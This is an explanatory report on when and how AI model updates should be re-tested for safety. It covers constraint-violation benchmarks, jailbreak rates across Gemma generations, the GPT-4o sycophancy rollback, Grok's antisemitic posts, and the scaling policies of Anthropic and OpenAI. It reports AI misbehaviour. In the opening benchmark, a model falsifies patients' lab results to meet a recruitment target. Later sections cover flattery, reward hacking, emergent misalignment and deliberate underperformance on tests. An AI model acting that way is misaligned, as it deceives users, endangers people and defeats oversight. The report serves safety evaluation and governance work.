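*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 tasks in which following the rules meant missing a performance target. In one, an agent had to recruit at least 50 patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file were eligible. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they would qualify. Agents attempted each task in two wordings, and a panel of AI judges decided whether they had deliberately broken the rules. The table shows how often the judges found that they had, for an older and a newer model from each of nine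 product families.

| Family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 → 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT (5.1 → 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, small (3-30B → 3.6-27B) | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 (0905 → 2.6) | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus (4.5 → 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM (4.6 → 5.1) | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Minimax M (2 → 2.7) | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large (3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview) | 35.4% | 28.8% |
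| Gemini Pro (3.0 → 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The violation rate rose in four model families and fell in five, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were large enough to rule out chance. Violations by GLM, Minimax and Gemini Pro became clearly less severe. The tasks were artificial, the judges were language models without human checks, and the rates don't predict how often agents would break rules in real use. The results still show that a customer can't assume a newer version will behave at least as well as the old one.

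Other comparisons found large improvements. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, ran matched combinations of task and surrounding software four times with each model. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least one compromised run on 403 of 719 combinations, while Opus 4.8 had at least one on 183. Opus 4.8 had no compromised runs on 227 combinations where Opus 4.6 had at least one, and the reverse happened on only seven. By the same measure, Qwen3.8-27B improved on Qwen3.5-27B on 310 combinations and did worse on five. The gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller. On combinations where both models had at least one compromised run, the average share of compromised runs fell only from 93.6% to 89.0%.

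*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that assists patients and found that newer models generally broke safety rules less often. The Claude and GPT families improved consistently, but the trend was weaker or uneven in others, including Gemini and Qwen. The average trend across the industry is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular update is safe.

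A comparison can also miss a bad version between two better ones. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) studied the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is also secure. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened in a middle version and had narrowed by the newest, so comparing only the first and last versions would suggest steady progress. The widening appeared only when the researchers sampled 50 answers per task, not when they sampled one.

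*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports a similar reversal in four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Automated attacks designed for each model succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. With three runs per model, the differences are not statistically significant, although Gemma 3 did worst in every run. Mitra cannot identify the cause. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, which may have disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 can process them too, and the models also differ in size.

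Mitra's results also show a weakness in the common practice of checking updates by replaying attacks that worked on earlier versions. Attacks developed against other Gemma generations succeeded only 4.5–6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, compared with 33.7% for attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself. A developer who only replayed old attacks could have mistaken the most vulnerable generation for a safe one. Replaying old attacks still shows whether a fixed vulnerability has returned, but finding new vulnerabilities requires searching for new attacks on the updated model.

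### Fixes with side effects

Improving one kind of safety can leave another unchanged or make it worse. In Mitra's tests, the success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 83.3% on Gemma 3 to 1.9% on Gemma 4, but attacks that sought misinformation succeeded 52.8% of the time on Gemma 4, up from 16.7% on Gemma 2. The misinformation figure varied widely between runs. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have missed this weakness.

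*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites work by Liu and colleagues in which safety training made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but less robust at classification, the task of sorting inputs into categories. This could create a new risk for a company that uses the same model to chat with customers and to sort their reports by urgency, because the update would improve the model's jailbreak test results while making the sorting worse.

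There can also be a trade-off between safety and usefulness. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examined what models do when a user asks for something ordinary, such as a translation, but supplies harmful text. Of the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo tested, the oldest performed best in general and was the most willing to process such text. The second performed worst and was the least willing, and the third was somewhat more willing than the second. A developer who improves a model that refuses too much therefore needs to repeat the misuse tests that the more cautious version passed.

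### What observation of live services can show

Customers who rent a model may have to infer from changes in its behaviour that it has been updated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to do this, tested how well the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could tell prime numbers from composite ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose.

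Critics objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost ability. Chen and colleagues' explanation was that the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, which partly supports the criticism. The model may still have been able to do the task with a different prompt.

Safety testers also need to distinguish capability from propensity. A model that stops answering dangerous chemistry questions after an update may still be able to answer them. But if an update leads a model to encourage users to harm themselves, that change in behaviour is dangerous in itself.

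Frequent tests make it easier to date a change. Tests run only in March and June can't show when the behaviour changed between them, or whether it changed more than once. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions every month, and some of them every day. Daily tests can date a sudden change to within a day, which helps a customer match it to an announced update or a rise in complaints.

Real conversations show how people use a system, but they make versions harder to compare. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored 14,420 conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and recorded which model version answered each one. Newer versions answered later conversations, and people who ended up on a smaller "mini" model may have differed from other users. Differences in safety scores could therefore come from the model, the date or the users. Giving the same conversations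 to both versions, as OpenAI's replay experiments did, avoids this problem as long as the old version is still available.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

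The update had passed most of its checks:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, focused on malicious users and on sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users, people seemed to like the new model.
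- Experts who tried it by hand were less sure, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process. It relied on the favourable numbers despite the experts' doubts.

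The A/B test was especially poor at catching this fault. One of the changes had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also relied on signals such as these ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, both the training and the test would be biased towards it. OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

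The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a release even when other measures look good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model first.

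### Grok's changed instructions

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that fed into Grok and accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot.

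xAI then looked for the lines responsible through ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines on his blog. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that in its reply, so a hateful post could draw a hateful answer. A third asked it to reply like a human and be engaging. The last two sound harmless, and a reviewer could easily have approved them.

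The old instructions may not fully explain Grok's offensive posts. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She also thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. Outsiders can't separate these causes because they can't repeat xAI's experiments.

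xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt, but soon had to change the instructions again. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt on 15 July to stop this.

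According to xAI, the update that caused the antisemitic posts involved no new model and no deliberate change to the instructions. A rule requiring tests after each new model or whenever someone edited the prompt would therefore not have triggered a test. A developer can guard against this by recording the complete instructions that reach the model and blocking any version that has not passed a test.

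### Why effort is a poor guide to risk

Developers cannot judge an update's risk by how much work or computation went into it, because the risk depends largely on what the training examples teach. In their fine-tuning experiments, Wang and colleagues trained some copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers and others on 6,000 correct answers in the same fields. The two kinds of training used about the same amount of data and computation, but only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment.

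Even when more training adds risk, the risk may not rise steadily. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of its coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe point. A developer could have stopped there and kept nearly all the benefit, but only by testing behaviour as well as task progress during training.

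Computation is a better guide to new capabilities. A model trained with much more of it can usually do more, so its developer has good reason to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities. But Davidson and colleagues' survey of post-training techniques showed that cheap updates can matter for capabilities too. For refusals and other behaviour, a low cost offers no reassurance. A policy that exempted every update costing less than $1,000 in computation would have exempted both the $0.20 fine-tuning run and the code change that brought back Grok's old instructions.

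## Deciding whether an update is large enough to require new tests

Developers can't practically run a full assessment after every edit, so they need a way to identify the updates that require new tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that evaluations can't run constantly. Developers therefore rely on a safety buffer, measured in months or in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). Effective compute is also one of four common ways to measure an update.

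| Measure | What it measures | How to compute it | Updates it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of effective compute | Growth in ability | Find how much more computation the old training methods would need to match the new model | Changes to refusals, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Jump in benchmark scores | Change in average performance on standard tests | Run both versions on the same tests and subtract | Gains in one dangerous field, and most changes in behaviour |
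| Share of requests handled differently | Change in what the system does | Run both versions on the same requests and count the differences | Changes on rare requests or on new kinds of request |
| Expert judgement | Whether a change could affect safety | Read the list of changes and trace their likely effects | Effects that nobody expects and changes that nobody reports |

### Effective compute

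A new model can be better than the last because its developer used more training computation or used it more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two. If a developer doubles the computation and its new methods are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early paper on the idea, estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Computation grew by a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 25. The paper calls this estimate speculative.

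Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, defined a K-fold increase in effective compute to mean that a new model performs as well as a baseline model would with K times the training computation. To calculate K, a developer can train models of several sizes with the old methods, plot their performance against computation, and find the point on the curve that matches the new model's performance.

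Whether an update is large enough to require new tests can depend on which tests the developer uses to measure it and how much weight each one gets. Suppose a new model performs like a baseline with 6 times the computation on coding, but only 1.5 times on biology. A geometric average with equal weights gives a factor of 3. If coding gets three quarters of the weight, the factor is 4.2, which is enough to exceed a fourfold threshold.

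*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) compares two kinds of test. The first measures a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text. Loss changes smoothly with computation and is hard to manipulate, but it has little direct connection to harm. The second measures scores on practical tasks, which are closer to real harm but can jump suddenly. A company could also choose favourable tasks or design a model to underperform on them, and it is unclear which prompting techniques to allow. Outsiders would need confidential information to check the result, and publishing it could reveal how much a company's algorithms have improved. The paper therefore recommends that companies use effective compute internally and advises regulators against using it for now.

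Improvements made after the initial training are even harder to place on this scale. Anthropic had no measure for the combined effect of fine-tuning and better elicitation, so its policy required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of these improvements had accumulated. But the gain over six months can be small or as large as Toolformer's, which was more than 20-fold.

An update too small to require new tests can still change how safely a model behaves, as the release of Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 shows. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the model had less than four times the effective compute of Opus 4, and less than six months' worth of other improvements had accumulated, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic ran some anyway. The share of harmful requests that received a harmless response rose from 97.27% to 98.76%, so the share that received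 a harmful one fell by more than half. In simulated conversations, the new model cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

Those changes were improvements, and the fourfold threshold was meant to catch dangerous capabilities, not shifts in behaviour. But an equally large change for the worse would also have stayed below the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that training computation is an even less direct indicator of risk than capabilities are, and should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Adjusting the computation figure for better algorithms makes it a closer measure of capability but does not account for refusals and safeguards.

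### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are easier to obtain, since most developers run standard tests before a release. The developer has to test the old and new versions with the same prompts, tools and token limits, or a difference in scores may come from the test setup.

An average score can hide a dangerous gain. If a model's cybersecurity score rises by 20 points and its scores on nine other tests stay the same, the average rises by only two points. Near the maximum score, a small rise can also mean a large proportional drop in errors. A model that improves from 97% to 99% makes only a third as many errors.

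An updated model can also score higher but behave worse, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with bodies, warns against deploying an update merely because it improves average benchmark performance. An updated warehouse robot might finish more tasks by moving faster near people. A developer who wants to use benchmark changes to trigger new tests should set separate limits for each dangerous field and for refusals, and look more closely at a change in either direction.

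### The share of requests handled differently

*RADE* proposes a statistic that measures changes in behaviour directly. Let x be a request drawn from the system's normal mix of use, and let g(x) be the outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Behavioural drift is the probability that the old and new versions give different outcomes on the same request:

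D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

To estimate D, a developer runs both versions on a fixed set of requests and divides the number of changed outcomes by the total. If 60 of 3,000 outcomes change, D is about 2%.

Drift can reveal changes that failure rates conceal. Suppose each version fails on 50 of 1,000 requests, but on different ones.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 900 | 50 |
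| Old version fails | 50 | 0 |

Both versions have a failure rate of 5%, so comparing the rates would show no change, but 100 of the 1,000 outcomes differ, a drift of 10%. If the old failures were clumsy refusals and the new ones are leaks of private data, the update has made the system much more dangerous.

Claude Opus 4.1 is a milder real example. Anthropic tested it for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task properly. On average, it did this as often as Opus 4, but it did so slightly more often on some tests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to exploit loopholes in real use.

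If a change affects one request in 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same calculation as the rule of three. Seeing it once shows that something changed but gives only a rough idea of how often.

Some drift is noise, because a language model can handle the same request differently on two attempts. If a system refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version will differ on it half the time. A developer can measure this background rate by running the old version twice, then check whether drift after the update exceeds it.

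*RADE* also points out that drift is not a failure in itself, since an update may improve outcomes. The statistic identifies which requests to inspect, but it can't detect a change in the content of an answer when both versions answer. A medical assistant that used to recommend a safe dose and now recommends a fatal one would show no drift under the four outcomes above. The developer needs to grade the answers too, and count harmful and harmless answers as different outcomes.

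### How much old evidence survives

With outcomes graded in this way, drift limits how far the failure rate can have moved. Let f_old and f_new be the two versions' failure rates. Let b be the share of requests on which the old version succeeded and the new one fails, and c the share on which the reverse happened. Then

f_new = f_old + b − c

Since c can't be negative and b can't be larger than D,

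f_new ≤ f_old + D

If the old version failed on 5% of requests and the update changed the outcome of 2%, the new version fails on at most 7%. Inspecting the requests whose outcomes changed gives a more exact figure. If 0.5% of all requests went from success to failure and 1.5% went from failure to success, the new failure rate is 4%.

Comparing both versions on the same requests can save a lot of work when software can recognise an unchanged outcome but experts have to judge a new one. If 2% of outcomes change across 10,000 requests, the experts need to grade only 200. The comparison can also measure common failures more precisely. Suppose the old version failed on 5% of 100,000 tests. Grading only the new version on 3,000 requests would measure its failure rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. If both versions run on those 3,000 requests and no outcome changes, the new rate is probably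 within about a quarter of a point of 5%.

For rare failures, sampling error makes the bound much less useful. Suppose the old version passed all 3,000 of its tests, and a comparison of the two versions on another 3,000 requests found no changed outcomes. The 95% upper limits on the old version's failure rate and on the rate of changed outcomes are then each about 0.1%. Adding them gives a limit of about 0.2% on the new version's failure rate, with at least 90% confidence, because either limit could be wrong. If the developer had instead graded the new version's 3,000 outputs and found no failures, the limit would have been about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

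The loss is far greater when the old evidence was very strong. If the old version was known to fail at most once in a million requests, a comparison that limits drift to one in 1,000 shows only that the new version fails at most about 1,001 times in a million. Keeping the new limit within twice the old one would require about three million comparisons with no changes. So for catastrophic failures, a small comparison can show that an update has done obvious damage, but it can't show that the old limit still holds.

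The bound also applies only to the mix of requests that the developer sampled. Attackers choose unusual requests on purpose, so a drift of 0.1% in ordinary use is weak evidence of how many attacks now work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the legal consequence of drift in deployed systems: a provider that can't detect it can't tell whether the system remains within the boundaries of its original assessment.

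### Expert judgement

Some updates change what harm a system could do before they change any test score. For example, an expert can see the danger of letting an agent make payments without running a benchmark. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change, in which reviewers work out what the change could affect. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to core behaviour, the system's physical authority or the hazards around it may require a new system evaluation. *Update Opacity* lists less obvious changes that can also matter, including new software libraries, relabelled data and a different procedure for human oversight.

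*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, goes further and treats every intervention as "a new claim" that needs its own evidence, even if the intervention is meant to make the system safer. If a company adds human review, someone has to check that the reviewers catch errors. A service that changes several times a day can't be fully assessed each time, but small claims can be supported with less evidence.

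Experts can still misjudge an update, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and they may face pressure not to delay a launch. Anthropic's 2025 policy limited this risk by using judgement to add tests, not to skip them. A responsible officer could order a comprehensive assessment even when an update was below the numerical thresholds.

Terms such as "material change" give experts little guidance. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that governance frameworks rarely tie these terms to clear behavioural thresholds. They propose three kinds of trigger:

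- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation if benchmark scores or refusals change beyond a set limit, or if a new dangerous capability appears.
- A drift trigger requires the provider to update its documentation if behaviour shifts across a large set of prompts.
- A component trigger requires the provider to log and disclose changes to parts such as system prompts, classifiers, tools, routing and computation limits.

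Abraham and Bucknall give only illustrative thresholds for when an update requires new tests, and they haven't tested the scheme. Under it, adding a new tool would require disclosure but no test unless a capability trigger also applied. That seems too weak for a tool that can move money or run code. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers may tune a system to a fixed set of tests while its behaviour changes in ways those tests don't cover. Changing the tests regularly or giving outside evaluators unpublished ones would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

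### Many small updates

A threshold can also miss a large cumulative increase if the developer compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose each update raises effective compute by a factor of 1.3. Ten updates would raise it nearly 14-fold, but none would come close to a fourfold threshold on its own. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version avoids this problem.

| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully assessed version | Full assessment? |
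|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | No |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | No |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.8 | Yes |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | No |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.9 | No |

The sixth update triggers a full assessment and becomes the new baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy used this kind of comparison. A lighter evaluation after the third update would not have reset the baseline, because it would not have shown that the risk was acceptable.

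Drift accumulates too, although it adds up instead of multiplying. If a request has a different outcome after ten updates, the outcome must have changed in at least one of them, so total drift is at most the sum of the ten drifts. Ten updates that each change 1% of outcomes could together change up to 10%. The real figure may be lower because later updates can reverse earlier changes. The developer can measure it by comparing the latest version's outcomes with those of the last fully assessed version.

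To compare an updated system with the old version, the developer has to keep the old version runnable. Stored results are enough to repeat the comparison on old requests, but comparing the versions on new requests requires running the old system, including its prompt, tools and filters. Customers often can't make this comparison. Abraham and Bucknall found that the model name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over 19 months. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that they are using the same version they tested.

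A developer may also compare an update with the most capable model it has already assessed, even one from a different product line. Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5 and separately reports that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

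The separate check is needed because a less capable model can still behave worse. Comparing it with a stronger model can also mislead if the stronger model had fewer users or stricter safeguards. A capability that was acceptable when 50 trusted partners had access may not be acceptable when millions of customers do.

### Four hard cases

A one-line change to the system prompt doesn't change effective compute and may barely change benchmark scores. Drift is the most useful of the numerical measures here, but only if the test includes requests that the new line affects. If the line affects one request in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including one. Developers should therefore add requests chosen to trigger the new instruction, such as hostile posts if the line tells a chatbot to match a user's tone. They usually don't need to repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities,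 provided those tests already used prompts at least as effective as the new one at eliciting those capabilities.

A distilled model is a smaller, cheaper model trained on a larger one's outputs. Its effective compute and benchmark scores may both be lower than the original's, so a threshold triggered only by increases would exempt it. The original's capability tests provide some evidence that the smaller model is less capable. But the smaller model may not have learned to refuse everything the original refuses, and lower prices make repeated attempts more affordable. Suppose an attacker can afford 100 attempts with the large model, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 63%. If the small model succeeds half as often but costs a tenth as much, the same money buys 1,000 attempts and the chance rises to over 99%. This assumes that attempts are independent and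 that the attacker can recognise success. The developer therefore needs to repeat the safeguard tests and reconsider how capable the model is on a fixed budget.

A new tool with the same weights can defeat a drift test completely. Requests collected before an assistant could make payments are unlikely to ask for one, so both versions may handle all of them identically. If a share w of future requests are of a new kind that the developer hasn't tested, the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

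f_new ≤ (1 − w)(f_old + D) + w

If the old failure rate is 0.1%, there is no drift and 2% of requests are new, the new rate could be as high as 2.1%, since every untested request might fail. Expert review is the best way to notice this update, which adds a new tool. The developer then needs to test the new actions, including how the tool handles a malicious document or a mistaken amount, and repeat any capability test that the tool could make easier, unless the original testers gave the model an equivalent tool.

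When a developer loosens a safeguard for trusted users, the model's abilities stay the same and ordinary users see no difference, so drift measured on ordinary users' requests would be zero. Among trusted users, the update is meant to cause a large drift, so the size of the drift can't show whether the change is safe. Capability tests run without safeguards remain valid because they never relied on the safeguard, but the earlier safeguard tests no longer apply to trusted users.

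In such cases, Anthropic's 2025 policy required other controls that gave equivalent assurance, such as vetting users, securing access, monitoring activity and planning for incidents. The developer now needs to test those controls instead of the filter. If 200 organisations have trusted access and each has a 1% chance per year of losing an account to theft, the chance of at least one theft within a year is about 87%. The developer should therefore test how quickly it would notice a stolen account and shut it down.

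## What developers' policies and laws require

Developers wrote most of the rules on repeating safety evaluations themselves. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. It also describes these policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each began with a numerical rule for when to test again but have since dropped it.

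### Anthropic's testing interval, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through training. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give a warning while dangerous capabilities were still a sixfold rise in effective compute away.

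The fourfold testing interval was short enough for the sixfold safety margin. A model that falls just short of triggering the warning is about a factor of 6 from the danger, and it is still a factor of 1.5 away when the next test comes after a fourfold rise. Testing after every eightfold rise would have been too late.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not predict that buffer confidently with its methods. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and that the three extra days had improved the tests.

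Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

This argument has some merit. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning improved performance by more than a ninefold increase in training computation would. A hurried test that left it out could therefore underestimate a model's capabilities by more than the entire sixfold buffer. But a three-day overrun is weak evidence that the interval should be three months longer, and a dangerous change can go unnoticed in that time. Anthropic could have kept a quarterly deadline for quick automated tests and allowed more time for the thorough ones. Version 2 did include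 a quicker preliminary assessment, but required it only "routinely", with no set interval.

Under version 2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold for dangerous capabilities, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This required it to strengthen its safeguards and do a further assessment to check whether even the stronger ones were enough.

### Regular reports in place of fixed tests

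Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no compute multiple or testing interval. Instead, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models, and some that it uses only internally, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

Two events require an extra analysis between reports:

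- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy does not define "significantly". The old fourfold threshold was hard to measure against, but it gave employees and outsiders a specific number to argue about. Under the new rule, Anthropic and a critic can disagree about whether an increase was significant without either being clearly wrong.

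The baseline has changed too. Under version 2, Anthropic compared a new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Under version 3.4, it compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, and an analysis in a system card (the document that accompanies a release) is enough. If models improve in small steps, each could therefore be compared with a baseline that the previous system card had just raised. The regular Risk Report limits this problem because it must cover the combined result within six months.

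Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also argues that one company's restraint could make the world less safe if competitors with weaker protections carried on. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also thinks that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react.

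### A duty to report is not a duty to test again

A Risk Report must give the results of capability and alignment evaluations for each model it covers, but the policy sets no maximum age for those results. Suppose Anthropic tests a model in January, releases it in February and still sells it in August. The August report has to cover the model, but Anthropic could repeat the January results and argue that they still apply. The policy also allows the company to analyse similar models together, which makes it easier to reuse old results.

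The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the misalignment section runs for nearly 60 pages before it reaches a heading for models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". The part under that heading takes up about one page. Anthropic may have good reasons for this, since the most capable models probably pose the greatest risk, and the brevity doesn't show that the company left older models untested. But a model's inclusion in a published report doesn't prove that anyone has repeated the tests on it.

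Unlike a test, a report requires Anthropic to reconsider its decision to accept the risk and explain why the benefits justify the risk that remains. The company must also disclose where its safeguards departed from what the previous report described.

The report needs approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted text, which gives employees who know a result's age a chance to object.

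Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check does not cover whether its conclusions about risk were right.

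### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for automated research has already caused a disagreement. Under Anthropic's July policy, the company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also does so if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

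Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the speed.

Under the July version, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its normal speed without the tools, but they bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. The threshold is still not crossed, because the overall rate has not risen.

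METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in place on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from the company's amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the system card for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic concluded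 with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. But the rule on outside review depends on whether a *model* has crossed the threshold. A company that reaches the threshold through expected progress could therefore argue that the review is not yet compulsory, even though the policy's definition of the threshold includes such progress.

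METR's two findings are also compatible. An early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low, so that the developer has time to respond. A developer that waits for clear evidence from its current models may lose some of that time.

### OpenAI's move from a number to judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major breakthrough in algorithms. If effective compute grew 16-fold in small steps, the doubling rule would have required about four rounds of testing, compared with two under Anthropic's fourfold rule.

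The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, dropped the doubling rule. It instead listed the systems that need evaluation:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any AI agent, including an important one used only inside the company, that substantially extends what AI systems can do
- an existing model whose deployment conditions change so much that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, for example because OpenAI allows fine-tuning or releases the weights
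- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

The third item covers changes that effective compute misses. The last is hard to apply because OpenAI can't know that an update has brought an unexpectedly large gain until it has measured the gain. The framework partly solves this by separating automated tests, which are practical to run often, from deeper investigations by experts. The automated tests can identify the surprising update, provided someone runs them on every update and they measure the right abilities.

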